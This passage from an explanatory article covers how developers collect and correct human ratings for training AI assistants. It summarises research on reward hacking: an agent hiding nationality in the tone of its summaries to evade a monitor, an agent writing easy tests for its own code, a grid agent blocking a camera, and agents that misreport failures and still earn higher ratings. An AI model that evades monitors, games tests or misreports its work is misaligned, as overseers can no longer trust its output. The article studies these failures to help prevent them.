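γ sets how much less each later step counts, and the bracket is the difference between the best and worst possible experience in one step. If each day counts 10 per cent less than the day before and this difference is one point, the limit is 4.3 points after a week and about 0.4 after a month. These are worst-case limits, and the quality of most travel advice becomes clear much sooner. The formula also doesn't account for the unrelated events that can affect the rating during a longer wait.

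### The case for approval before outcomes

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, recommend keeping outcomes out of the rating altogether. Their concern is with agents that take many steps, because an early step can set up a later trick. For example, an agent might write the tests that will be used to judge its own code. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each step credit for everything that follows it, while their method scores each step by itself:

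$$\text{ordinary: } r(s_i,a_i)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}r(s_j,a_j)\Big],\qquad \text{MONA: } r^{I}(s_i,a_i)+r^{A}(s_i,a_i)$$

Here *a*<sub>i</sub> is the action the agent takes in situation *s*<sub>i</sub>, and *r*<sup>I</sup> is the immediate reward. The approval *r*<sup>A</sup> is a supervisor's judgement of how useful the action will be, made without seeing what it leads to. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only if the supervisor can see why each action is useful. An action that helps only by setting up a later trick gets no extra reward.

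In one experiment, an agent rewrote each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from its own summary whether to approve the loan. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

With ordinary training, the agent learned to convey an applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary. It wrote that a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 had a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only her nationality to English, it warned that she had very little money to spare. The monitor didn't detect this. The agent trained with MONA scored about as high as an agent could without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality didn't affect its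 decisions.

In the coding experiment, the agent with ordinary training wrote tests that were correct but too easy, then wrote code that passed them but did badly on better tests. The MONA agent scored lower on its own tests but wrote better code. In a simple grid game, an ordinary agent learned to block a camera with one box so that it could score twice, while the MONA agent didn't block the camera.

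In the experiment most relevant to hindsight ratings, Farquhar and colleagues changed the source of the approval. They had a fixed copy of the model finish each loan application, and used the quality of the copy's decision as the approval for the agent's summary. The agent again learned to hint at nationality through its tone, and the fixed copy acted on the hint. Basing approval on outcomes made it unreliable, even though the agent's own later steps no longer counted.

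Decoupled approval, which Jonathan Uesato and colleagues proposed in 2020, has a similar aim. The system takes one action, and the supervisor judges a separately chosen action that the system could have taken. The action taken therefore can't bias the supervisor in its own favour. Farquhar and colleagues consider this close to their method but dependent on stronger assumptions.

They also reply directly to Liang and colleagues, saying they would rather keep outcomes hidden from raters and address flattery in other ways, such as giving raters better tools for spotting it. They rank ways to produce approval by safety, with a supervisor's own prediction among the safest, simulated outcomes lower, and real outcomes last. Even skilled forecasters can cause trouble, because traders in a prediction market might notice the hint about nationality, correctly expect a high score, and so lead the supervisor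 to approve the trick.

But MONA doesn't prevent an agent from raising false hopes, because a single flattering answer can do that without any later step. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the agent still has an incentive to make a rater think its action will turn out well, as when a shopping chatbot lies about a television.

### The case for rewarding consequences

Reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that a system can't discover strategies people undervalue if people judge its actions before seeing the consequences. They want rewards to be "grounded" in what happens in the world, such as exam results or a heart rate. These rewards can include people's reports of their own experience. For example, the opinion of someone who has eaten a cake is better evidence of whether it was good than an expert's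 opinion of the recipe.

The standard example is a 2016 game of Go between the champion Lee Sedol and AlphaGo, a program whose development Silver led. AlphaGo's 37th move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues accept that their method would probably not have found it, because no human supervisor would have approved. But they point out that the rules of Go define winning exactly. When the measure of success is flawed, a move that nobody understands may be brilliant or may exploit the flaw, and people may be unable to tell which.

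Each side is therefore right about different tasks. Silver and Sutton's argument is strongest when the system can't influence how the result is measured and experts can't predict it well. The case for approval in advance is strongest when an agent works for hours and can affect the evidence that people later use to judge it. A single piece of advice gives the system few later steps to exploit, and judging it in hindsight fixes a problem that advance approval doesn't.

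Developers can also use outcomes to train the raters instead of the assistant. A travel company could work out from a thousand past connections how often each kind succeeds, then give raters those figures for judging new advice. No single storm would then affect a rating. The raters would still learn from results, though more slowly, and someone would have to check that the assistant hadn't influenced the records.

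### When checking the result makes ratings worse

Users who check an agent's work usually become better judges of it, but they can also start to blame it for following their instructions. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao et al., 2026) tested agents that use websites for simulated users. On tasks that required changing something on a site, each user gave one rating when the agent finished and another after seeing what had changed.

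In 138 of the runs that lost points, the agent stopped before the final step because the user had asked it to, for example so they could review a job offer before it went out. The official checker counted these runs as failures.

| | Runs | Rating at delivery | Rating after checking | Judged done at delivery | Judged done after checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped as the user asked | 138 | 3.69 | 1.86 | 62% | 7% |
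| Failed and reported it accurately | 130 | 3.13 | 2.31 | 41% | 24% |
| Failed and misreported it | 75 | 3.47 | 2.63 | 55% | 33% |

After checking, the users gave their lowest ratings to the agents that had obeyed them. Training on those ratings would teach an agent to send offers nobody had approved. Agents that misreported a failure also kept higher ratings than honest ones, even after the users had seen the site.

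The drop for obedient agents may be due in large part to the set-up. Each simulated user still had the original task description, which included the final step, and seeing an unchanged site probably drew the user's attention to that step. Li and colleagues therefore treat the rating at delivery as the better measure of whether the agent served the user. A real person would be more likely to remember asking for a draft, but a form that asks only whether the offer went out could lead them to make the same mistake. Showing users their request next to the result should help.

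Checking improved the ratings overall, raising the chance that a successful run was rated higher than a failed one from 62 to 76 per cent (counting ties as half). But part of this improvement came from users making the same mistake as the checker, which counted correct stops as failures. The ratings are also only a rough guide to real opinion. On a sample of the tasks, two human annotators gave exactly the same score as the simulated user only 32 to 38 per cent of the time.

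### Separate questions for conduct and result

Developers can separate the assistant's conduct from the results by asking users two questions: "Given what it could have known, did the assistant handle your request well?" and "Did things turn out as you wanted?" The second question lets users report a disappointing result without marking down the assistant's conduct. It also gives developers a record of the outcome, which they often lack otherwise.

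Asking users about conduct and results separately won't make their answers about conduct independent of the result, and telling them to ignore the outcome probably won't either. Baron and Hershey asked only about the thinking behind a decision, and even students who said that outcomes shouldn't count let outcomes affect their ratings. A developer can measure how much either change helps by running the outcome-swap test with and without it.

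A more reliable approach is to ask users to rate the assistant's conduct before they travel, when the result can't affect their answer, and to ask factual questions after the trip, such as whether the booking existed and whether they caught the flight. Factual answers leave less room for blame than opinions do, and they reveal false promises that the early rating would miss. Asking for the same opinion twice is less useful, because some people will remember their first answer and repeat it.

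### Showing raters what the system knew

Someone who rates travel advice after a storm needs to know what information the assistant had when it gave the advice. The rating form can show the forecast, the timetable and how often travelers usually make that connection. Some people will still blame the advice for bad luck, but they will have less reason to assume the assistant ignored a warning. The developer should take this information from its logs rather than let the assistant write it, because the assistant may learn to make tasks look difficult if that earns better ratings.

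Raters also need to know what the system can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people compared pairs of videos of a self-driving car, one with faster driving and one with more cautious driving. Some participants had first watched the car drive well, and others had watched it crash. Those who had seen the crash chose the cautious driving more often (*p* = 0.015), although every video they compared showed legal driving.

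The effect was small, each group had 46 people, and neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no introductory video. The analysis also used only answers participants were extremely confident in. The result is still a useful warning that people's opinions of a system can affect how they rate a particular action.

These beliefs matter for training because the best action can depend on who carries it out. A perfect driver can take a short road along a cliff, but a clumsy one should take the long way round. In a small simulation, Dandekar and colleagues trained an agent that moved at random half the time. It scored −8.45 when the simulated rater assumed it never moved at random, and −7.36 when the rater knew how often it did. Too much caution also lowered the score. An agent that never moved at random scored 7.92 with a rater who knew this, but 3.49 with one who expected random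 moves a tenth of the time.

One recommendation is for developers to tell raters about a system's known limits. For a travel assistant, the rating form could state whether the assistant had access to live flight data. A rater who wrongly thinks it did will blame it for missing a delay it could not have detected.

### Comparing two answers to one request

Asking people to choose between two answers removes much of the effect of case difficulty, since both answers respond to the same request. But a user can experience the outcome of only one. A traveller who follows the careful answer rather than the quick one may learn that the flight she rejected left on time, but she won't know whether she would have reached the gate.

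If she compares the answers after her trip, she knows the result of one and can only imagine the result of the other. In the invented example, careful answers to hard requests fail half the time and quick ones 70 per cent of the time. If the careful answer fails, the quick one she didn't try may look better only because she hasn't seen it fail. Users should therefore either compare answers before acting, which brings back the problem of false hopes, or see a simulated outcome for each.

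Both simulations should use the same luck, because learning methods do better when they compare two choices under the same conditions. Suppose any trip lucky enough for a quick answer to succeed is also lucky enough for a careful one. With the same luck, the careful answer does better in 20 per cent of hard cases, and in the rest both succeed or both fail. If the developer simulates each trip separately, the careful answer does better in 35 per cent of hard cases and the quick one in 15 per cent, so 30 per cent of the comparisons with different outcomes favour the worse answer.

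When both simulated trips end the same way, raters can judge only the answers themselves. This is useful if they can assess the advice, but otherwise they may choose the more fluent answer.

### Judging by results or by decisions

Even with a clear question, a developer has to decide what an answer means. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compare two possibilities. Under the *partial-return* model, people prefer whichever sequence of events brought more reward. Under the *regret* model, they prefer the sequence whose decisions were closer to the best available:

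$$P_{\text{return}}(a\succ b)=\sigma(R_a-R_b),\qquad P_{\text{regret}}(a\succ b)=\sigma(G_b-G_a),\qquad G=\sum_t\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

*R* is the total reward in the sequence and *G* is the regret. *V*\* is the average result of making the best choice at that point, and *Q*\* is the average result of the choice made, followed by the best decisions. A good decision that turns out badly adds no regret, because *V*\* and *Q*\* are both averages over what could have happened.

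Suppose someone can either get nothing or take a gamble with equal chances of winning 11 and losing 10. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so it is the better choice.

| | Reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Gambled and won | 11 | 0 |
| Took nothing | 0 | 0.5 |
| Gambled and lost | −10 | 0 |

People who judge by results will rank the winning gamble first, taking nothing second and the losing gamble last, while people who judge by regret will rate both gambles equally and put taking nothing last. The models' predictions differ most for the losing gamble. The regret model predicts that 62 per cent of people will prefer it to taking nothing, while the partial-return model predicts that almost nobody will.

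If the prize falls from 11 to 9, the gamble loses 0.5 on average, so taking nothing becomes the better choice and the regret ranking reverses. The partial-return ranking stays the same. If raters always preferred the better result, a developer could never learn from their comparisons which gamble was worth taking. With the random errors that the formula allows, raters would prefer taking nothing to a win about 2 times in 100,000 when the prize is 11 and 12 times in 100,000 when it is 9. That difference is too small to measure reliably with any realistic set of ratings.

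*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that the standard approach always assumes that people judge by results. Knox and colleagues found that the regret model predicted people's choices better and led to better-behaved agents. But their human data came from a delivery game with no element of chance, so a good decision couldn't have an unlucky result. The data therefore don't show that people ignore luck, and the roulette experiments suggest that people don't ignore it. The regret model also assumes that raters can recognise the best decision, which is unlikely when they know less than the system does.

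### Training raters to judge decisions

Knox and colleagues suspected that people can judge a sequence by either its reward or its regret, and that training or a different rating form could lead them to use one or the other. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this in three ways in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*: they showed people the calculated reward or regret of each sequence, trained them to follow one of the models, or changed only the wording of the question.

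Showing people the figures and training them both brought their choices close to the intended model. Rewording the question also helped, but its effect was significant only for some models and settings, so a developer shouldn't expect much from wording alone. Showing the exact figures usually isn't possible because it requires knowing the true reward, which the developer is trying to learn. A travel company can approximate these figures by showing users the odds of making each connection.

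Training people also has practical limits. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked trained people to apply what they had learned to a new kind of task, those who had learned one of the models stopped following it, possibly because the work was too tiring. A company could train a small panel to judge one kind of request, but training millions of users would be impractical.

Telling people what their ratings are for can also change how they rate. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research showing that people who think they are teaching a system sometimes override their own judgement to instil the behaviour they want. Developers should therefore use the same explanation throughout a data set, so that they don't mistake the effect of a change in wording for a change in the assistant.

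### Matching the question to the task

The table applies these findings to common kinds of task. Its questions are starting points, and developers should test the wording on their own users.

| Type of task | When to ask | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Work that users can judge on sight, such as rewording an email | At once | Which of these two versions is better? |
| Advice that an informed person can judge but luck can spoil, such as a flight connection | Before the result, with the forecast and the odds on the form | Was this sound advice, given what the assistant could have known? |
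| Claims that users can check only later, such as a product's features | After the purchase, or after a simulated one that reveals the facts about every option | Was what the assistant told you true? |
| Actions on the user's behalf, such as a booking or refund | After the user has seen the records next to the original request | Did the assistant do what you asked, and stop where you asked? |
| Long jobs in which the agent can affect the evidence of its success | Before each important step | Do you understand this step, and does it make sense? |
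| Help that takes months to prove its value, such as tutoring | On a fixed later date, with a test if possible | What can you now do without help? |

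## Correcting ratings that have already been collected

Many developers inherit ratings that were collected with the wrong question or at the wrong time, and they can't ask again. They can still correct for any confounder that was recorded. In the invented example, careful answers average 3.45 stars and quick ones 3.75, although care helps in both hard and easy cases. If the difficulty of each case was recorded, simple arithmetic can correct the comparison. Correcting for an unrecorded confounder requires an experiment or an assumption.

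### Standardising by case difficulty

The first thing to try is averaging each style's ratings separately for hard and easy cases, then combining those averages in the same proportions for both styles:

$$\bar R_{\text{std}}(a)=\sum_d P(d)\,\bar R(a,d)$$

Here *a* is the style of answer, *d* is the level of difficulty and *P*(*d*) is the share of all cases at that level. Half of the 200 cases are hard, so the adjusted average is (3.25 + 4.25)/2 = 3.75 stars for careful answers and (2.75 + 4.00)/2 = 3.375 for quick ones. Careful answers now average 0.375 stars more than quick ones, whereas their raw average was 0.30 stars lower.

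Standardising assumes that, within both the hard and easy groups, the cases that got careful answers were no harder than those that got quick ones. A developer can look for violations of this assumption by comparing the cases on other features that were fixed before the answer. If careful answers in the hard group went mostly to forty-minute connections and quick ones mostly to sixty-minute connections, the group is too broad and needs splitting.

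Splitting the cases by more features soon leaves too few in each group to compare, though. Ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 possible groups, so most of the 200 cases would be the only one in their group. If a group contains only one style, the developer has to collect more answers or limit the conclusion to the kinds of case where both styles occur.

### Weighting by propensity

Weighting avoids the need for groups. The developer fits a model that predicts, from everything known before the answer, the probability *e* that a case would get the style it did get. This is the case's propensity. Each rating then counts in inverse proportion to it:

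$$\bar R_{\text{IPW}}(a)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\,a_i=a}\frac{r_i}{e(a\mid x_i)}$$

where *r*<sub>i</sub> is the rating, *x*<sub>i</sub> the request and *n* the number of cases of both styles.

| | Propensity | Weight | Ratings | Weighted ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, hard | 0.8 | 1.25 | 80 | 100 |
| Careful, easy | 0.2 | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Quick, hard | 0.2 | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Quick, easy | 0.8 | 1.25 | 80 | 100 |

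After weighting, each style has as many hard cases as easy ones, and the averages are again 3.75 and 3.375. The developer can train a reward model the same way by multiplying each example's loss by its weight.

For each style, the weights should add up to roughly the total number of cases, here 200. If they don't, the propensity model is wrong, but a model that leaves out something important can still produce weights that add up correctly.

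The other common failure is that a few ratings get very large weights. Statisticians measure this with the *effective sample size*, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. It is 64 here, so 100 ratings of one style carry about as much information as 64 unweighted ones. If the assistant had answered 98 of the 100 hard cases carefully and 2 quickly, and 2 of the 100 easy cases carefully and 98 quickly, the effective sample size would be about 8.

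Many developers cap the weights, which is called clipping. This reduces the noise but brings back some of the bias. In the example, capping the weights at 3 and dividing by the sum of the capped weights reduces the careful style's lead from 0.375 stars to 0.09. Recommender systems have long used weighting, and *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) still describes finding suitable propensities for them as a major challenge.

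### Doubly robust estimation

Standardising depends on predicting the ratings well, while weighting depends on predicting the style well. Doubly robust estimation combines them, so that only one has to be right:

$$\bar R_{\text{DR}}(a)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat m(x_i,a)+\frac{\mathbf 1\{a_i=a\}}{\hat e(a\mid x_i)}\big(r_i-\hat m(x_i,a)\big)\right]$$

The first term is a model's prediction of the rating that case *i* would get with style *a*. The second term adds the prediction's error, weighted by propensity, for the cases that did get that style.

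Suppose the prediction model leaves out difficulty, so it predicts 3.45 for every careful answer and 3.75 for every quick one. Its predictions for careful answers are 0.20 too high in hard cases and 0.80 too low in easy ones. With the right propensities, the correction is the average of −0.20 and 0.80, which is 0.30, and it raises the estimate for careful answers from 3.45 to 3.75. For quick answers, the correction is −0.375, which lowers the estimate from 3.75 to 3.375. If instead the predictions are right and the propensities are wrong, the estimates are still unbiased because the prediction errors average zero in each group.

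If both the predictions and the propensities are wrong, the method offers no protection. For example, if the predictions ignore difficulty and the propensities are one half for everybody, it simply returns the raw averages. If standardising and weighting give very different answers, at least one of them must be wrong. Agreement is less informative, because both may be wrong for the same reason.

### From two styles to whole answers

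Real answers vary in many ways, and a reward model can learn a false association between ratings and any word in them. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (Loghmani, 2025) tested this on answers from an academic question-and-answer site where users vote. Monday answers got more votes than Friday answers, apparently because more people visited the site early in the week. Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to the start of every Monday answer and trained a small model to prefer the answer with more votes.

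The bias in the data was slight. Among pairs with exactly one Monday answer, that answer won 52 per cent of the time. Yet the share of the model's answers containing "Happy" rose from 13.7 per cent, about the rate in the data, to 21.2 per cent. Comparing two answers to the same question removed the effect of the question's difficulty, but it couldn't remove the effect of the day because the answers had different dates.

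Loghmani also measured how much a model can learn without such comparisons, using headlines that the news site Upworthy had tested against each other. A model trained on the tests picked the better of two new headlines 82 per cent of the time. A model trained on the click rates of single headlines did so 74 per cent of the time, but it had far fewer headlines to learn from, which may explain part of the gap.

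The second model did best with a stronger penalty on complexity than the one that scored best on its validation data. Those data had the same monthly swings in clicks as the training data, so predicting the swings improved a model's validation score. A developer who tunes a correction by how well it predicts more of the same ratings will make the same mistake.

Weighting whole answers requires the probability of each text. Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, estimate how well a new model's texts would be rated by weighting existing ratings:

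$$\hat V=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P_{\text{new}}(y_i)}{P_{\text{data}}(y_i)}\,r_i$$

*P*<sub>new</sub> is the probability that the new model writes text *y*<sub>i</sub>, and *P*<sub>data</sub> is the probability that the text appeared in the data. Training then changes the model to increase this estimate. A second version adds predicted ratings, as in the doubly robust formula. This version is unbiased if either the data probabilities or the predicted ratings are correct, and the data probabilities are correct when researchers assign texts to readers at random.

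Lin and colleagues tested this on texts about the Hong Kong protests, which people had read in a randomised experiment and scored for how much the texts made them support US help. They trained a prediction model on the same scores with the sign reversed, so that it preferred the least persuasive texts. A language model trained on these predictions alone got significantly worse, while the doubly robust version held up because its weighted part still used the correct scores. This is encouraging for anyone who has a large set of confounded ratings and a small randomised one.

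With clean data, however, weighting alone beat the doubly robust version on the same texts, probably because the scores were so hard to predict that the predictions mostly added noise. GPT-4 judged these comparisons. It agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, which was only slightly better than chance.

Long answers make the weights unstable. If a new model makes every word of a 200-word answer 2 per cent more likely, the answer's weight is 1.02<sup>200</sup>, or about 52. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) therefore clips the weights in its version for paired comparisons. That version needs either a correct model of people's preferences or the correct probabilities for the model that wrote the answers. It also assumes that this model wrote both answers independently for each request, so it wouldn't remove the Monday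 effect.

### Correcting for who leaves a rating

The calculations so far assume that everyone leaves a rating. At the response rates used earlier, 10 per cent after a success and 30 per cent after a failure, a hundred careful answers (58 successes and 42 failures) receive on average 5.8 ratings of 4.5 stars and 12.6 ratings of 2.0 stars. The raw average falls from 3.45 to 2.79 for careful answers and from 3.75 to 3.09 for quick answers.

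The remedy is to weight again, this time by the probability ρ that an experience led to a rating:

$$\bar R(a)=\frac{\sum_{i}r_i\,/\,(e_i\,\rho_i)}{\sum_{i}1\,/\,(e_i\,\rho_i)}$$

with both sums over the rated answers in style *a*. A rating after a success gets an extra weight of 10 and a rating after a failure gets 3.33. Using only these weights restores the averages of 3.45 and 3.75, and including the propensities for style as well gives 3.75 and 3.375.

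Weighting uses the outcome to restore successes and failures to their true proportions. It does not control for the outcome, which would mean comparing users who had the same result.

To calculate ρ, the developer has to know how things turned out for people who left no rating, perhaps from records of who boarded. The method also assumes that users who rate feel much like users with the same outcome who don't. If only the angriest stranded travellers rate, the corrected average is still too low. The developer can test this assumption by reminding a random sample of users to rate. If the corrected average changes when more people respond, the correction has failed.

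Without outcome records, a developer may try to correct by topic. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, group conversations by subject and weight each group's approval rate by its share of all conversations:

$$\bar Q=\sum_c \pi_c\,q_c$$

where π<sub>c</sub> is topic *c*'s share of all conversations and *q*<sub>c</sub> is the approval rate among its rated ones. This works if, within a topic, good and bad answers are equally likely to get a rating. In the travel example they aren't. Treating hard and easy cases as the two topics gives averages of 3.25 and 2.87, both half a star too low.

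Morandi and Viswanathan also try to allow for different response rates after good and bad answers, and they explain why the counts alone can't reveal them. Suppose a topic has 1,000 conversations, 60 thumbs up and 120 thumbs down. All of these explanations fit equally well:

| Satisfied users | Rate when satisfied | Rate when dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 18% | 18% |
| 60% | 10% | 30% |
| 80% | 7.5% | 60% |

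Their solution starts from a rough estimate of how often satisfied users respond and how much more often dissatisfied ones do. In tests, its estimates of quality were off by 4 to 13 percentage points, compared with 25 to 43 for the raw ratings and 22 to 33 for versions without that starting information.

They simulated the ratings from a public dataset, so they knew roughly what to assume. They say any company can get the necessary figures from its own feedback channel. That seems optimistic, since thumbs down outnumber thumbs up two to one in every row of the table. A company would need outside evidence, such as a follow-up survey of randomly chosen users.

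### Learning from people who don't react

Copying and sharing raise the same problem in a harder form, because there is no thumbs down. As with Meta's heart reactions, silence doesn't have to mean dislike. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, propose a method called ImplicitRM that treats each copy as the product of two hidden facts:

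$$Y=Y^{*}\cdot T$$

*Y* is 1 if the user copied the answer, *Y*\* is 1 if they liked it, and *T* is 1 if they were inclined to act on their opinion. *Y*\* and *T* define four groups, three of which appear in the log only as uncopied answers. The groups' likely sizes depend on *p*, the estimated probability that the user liked the answer, and *t*, the estimated probability that they were inclined to act. The last two columns show the shares among uncopied answers when *p* is 0.6.

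| Group | In the log | Probability if not copied | Casual chat (*t* = 0.2) | Factual question (*t* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liked, inclined to act | Copied | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Liked, not inclined to act | Not copied | *p*(1 − *t*)/(1 − *pt*) | 55% | 13% |
| Disliked, inclined to act | Not copied | (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *pt*) | 9% | 78% |
| Disliked, not inclined to act | Not copied | (1 − *p*)(1 − *t*)/(1 − *pt*) | 36% | 9% |

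If a user doesn't copy an answer, that is strong evidence against the answer when the question was factual, but weak evidence in a casual chat.

ImplicitRM trains one estimator for *p*, which becomes the reward model, and another for *t*. Both are small networks on top of the same frozen language model. At each step the method calculates the group probabilities from the current estimates, holds them fixed, and uses them as partial labels. A copied answer gets the label 1 for both estimators. An uncopied one gets

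$$\tilde y=\frac{p(1-t)}{1-pt},\qquad \tilde t=\frac{(1-p)\,t}{1-pt}$$

and training minimises

$$\mathcal L_{\text{like}}=-\frac1N\sum_i\big[\tilde y_i\log p_i+(1-\tilde y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big],\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{act}}=-\frac1N\sum_i\big[\tilde t_i\log t_i+(1-\tilde t_i)\log(1-t_i)\big]$$

So an uncopied answer in the casual chat above would count as 55 per cent liked. Wang and colleagues prove that, if the group probabilities are correct, the first loss equals on average the loss a developer would get from knowing everybody's true opinion. The proof also assumes that, for a given request and answer, people who like the answer are no more or less inclined to act than people who don't.

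The condition about group probabilities is demanding because the method calculates them from the estimates it is training. The log records only how often people copy, which is *p* times *t*. A copying rate of 12 per cent fits *p* = 0.6 and *t* = 0.2 just as well as *p* = 0.2 and *t* = 0.6. The two losses are also symmetric, so the formulas don't determine which estimator represents liking and which represents acting. A developer could settle this by asking a random sample of users what they thought of an answer, whether or not they copied it. If the estimated *p* doesn't match their replies, the method has failed to separate liking from acting.

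Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on three public datasets with known labels. They hid some of the positive labels to imitate users who like an answer without copying it, trained reward models on what remained, and checked the models' predictions against the true labels. The table gives the share of the variation in the true labels that each model explained (*R*²).

| | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
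|---|---|---|---|
| Treating every uncopied answer as disliked | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Best of the other methods | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Most of the gain comes from not treating silence as dislike, a mistake that several older methods also avoid. ImplicitRM had the smallest errors on average on only one of the three datasets. Both parts of the method mattered. On PKU-SafeRLHF, *R*² fell to 0.68 without the group that liked the answer but didn't act, and to 0.65 when the researchers stopped updating the estimator for *t*.

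Wang and colleagues also used the reward model to train a 7-billion-parameter model to be safer. On HarmBench, a test that uses harmful requests, 92.6 per cent of the trained model's replies were safe, compared with 83.8 per cent when the reward model treated silence as dislike and 90.6 per cent with the best competing method.

The copying in these experiments was simulated, and the simulation left out the difficulty that the method is meant to solve. Real users copy code far more often than small talk, but Wang and colleagues describe hiding positive labels at random, so a liked answer had the same chance of being copied whatever the request. The simulated inclination to act also depended on whether the user liked the answer, which the proof assumes does not happen. The results show that ImplicitRM can recover missing approvals, but its ability to separate liking from acting in a real product's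 logs remains untested.

The method always treats copying an answer as a sign of approval, although people also copy answers by mistake or to complain about them. *CausalRM*, a related 2026 method, adds a model of such labelling errors and weights each rating by the probability that the user would give feedback. Neither method can correct for users who happily copied an answer before finding out that it was wrong.

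### Users' aims

Weighting ratings by difficulty and response rate does not correct for differences between users. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat one such difference, the user's aim, as another confounder.

Suppose nine in ten questions about business trips come from people who want to arrive as early as possible, and nine in ten questions about holidays come from people who want to avoid any risk of being stranded. A reward model trained on their ratings can predict those ratings well by favouring tight connections for business trips. It will then favour poor advice for business travellers who worry about being stranded, and a test set with the same split will hardly reveal the problem.

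Kobalczyk and van der Schaar apply three standard assumptions from causal inference. The first is that the recorded preference is the one the user would have for those answers. The second is that nothing unrecorded affects both what a user sees and how they judge it. The third is that every relevant combination of request, answer and aim has some chance of appearing in the data. The nine-to-one split weakens the third assumption, because only a tenth of the ratings can help separate the aim from the topic. If the split were complete, no method could separate them.

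The remedy is to record each user's aim, include it in the reward model, and deliberately collect ratings for rare combinations of aim and topic. In their experiments, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar gave the models each user's aim as an input. A deployed assistant usually has to infer the aim from the conversation, and any mistakes would reintroduce some of the confounding. A developer can check for this by testing separately on users whose aims are unusual for their topic.

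### When nobody recorded the difficulty

Developers have an advantage over hospitals in correcting for confounding. A doctor may choose a treatment because of something they noticed but didn't record, whereas a language model responds only to its input, and the developer can store all of it. If a single version of the assistant chose the style, then whatever led it to treat harder cases more carefully must have been in that input, even if the developer's difficulty score misses it. A propensity model that uses the full input can therefore remove confounding that would remain after adjusting for a simple hard-or-easy label.

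This fails if users choose the style, for instance with a button that makes the assistant think longer, because they may know things they didn't type. It also fails if the developer pools ratings from several versions without recording which version each rating came from, because the season could then affect both the version and the results.

The most reliable remedy is to choose between careful and quick answers at random for a small share of requests, so that hidden difficulty can't influence the choice. If everybody rates, about 160 ratings of each style would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the 0.375-star difference. Lin and colleagues' experiment suggests that a small randomised set can also help correct a much larger set that wasn't randomised.

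When randomising answers isn't possible, an *instrumental variable* may serve instead. This is something that changes which answer users get but has no other connection with how they rate it. Suppose the assistant gives careful answers 70 per cent of the time when its servers are quiet and 50 per cent when they are busy, and ratings average 0.075 stars higher in quiet periods. If *Z* is 1 in quiet periods and 0 in busy ones, the effect of care is

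$$\frac{\mathbb E[r\mid Z=1]-\mathbb E[r\mid Z=0]}{P(\text{careful}\mid Z=1)-P(\text{careful}\mid Z=0)}=\frac{0.075}{0.20}=0.375$$

This estimate is the average effect only for answers whose style the server load changed, and it is valid only if busier servers never make an answer more careful. Because load changes only a fifth of the answers, this method requires about 25 times as many ratings as a full experiment.

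The larger risk is that the instrument affects ratings in some other way. For example, storms that close airports make the servers busy and flight connections harder to make, which would make careful answers look better than they are. A developer should check whether recorded difficulty differs between busy and quiet periods, because if it does, unrecorded difficulty probably does too.

Loghmani used an instrument in a simulation about sports headlines. Each headline's score was the sum of how positive it sounded, how popular the team was, and some noise. In the harder version, popular teams tended to have less positive headlines, which cancelled out the benefit of sounding positive. Training on the raw scores barely changed how positive the headlines were (0.48 before, 0.49 after). Giving the reward model the team's popularity as an extra input barely helped (0.49 to 0.52, depending on how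 it was added). Using an instrument to estimate the effect of popularity, then subtracting that effect from the scores, raised positivity to 0.85. Training directly on positivity with similar noise raised it to 0.88.

That is a striking difference, but the simulation was favourable because popularity was recorded and its effect was additive. In real data, as Loghmani acknowledges, it is hard to know whether a factor is only a confounder. Clicks might rise one month because of better editors, and subtracting that rise would remove credit the headlines deserve.

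An instrument also can't fix every fault in a reward model. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends using one for models that have learned to favour long, confident answers. But if raters rate answers higher because they are long, length is a mediator, and even a perfect experiment would show that it raises ratings. The developer has to decide whether they want that influence, as they do with the outcome's influence.

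With neither an experiment nor an instrument, a developer can still ask how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to overturn the result. This is *sensitivity analysis*. One common version, which *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) uses, limits how far a hidden factor *u* can change the odds of getting a careful answer:

$$\frac{1}{\Lambda}\;\le\;\frac{e(x,u)\,/\,(1-e(x,u))}{e(x)\,/\,(1-e(x))}\;\le\;\Lambda$$

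If Λ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. If it is 2, the hidden factor can at most double or halve the odds.

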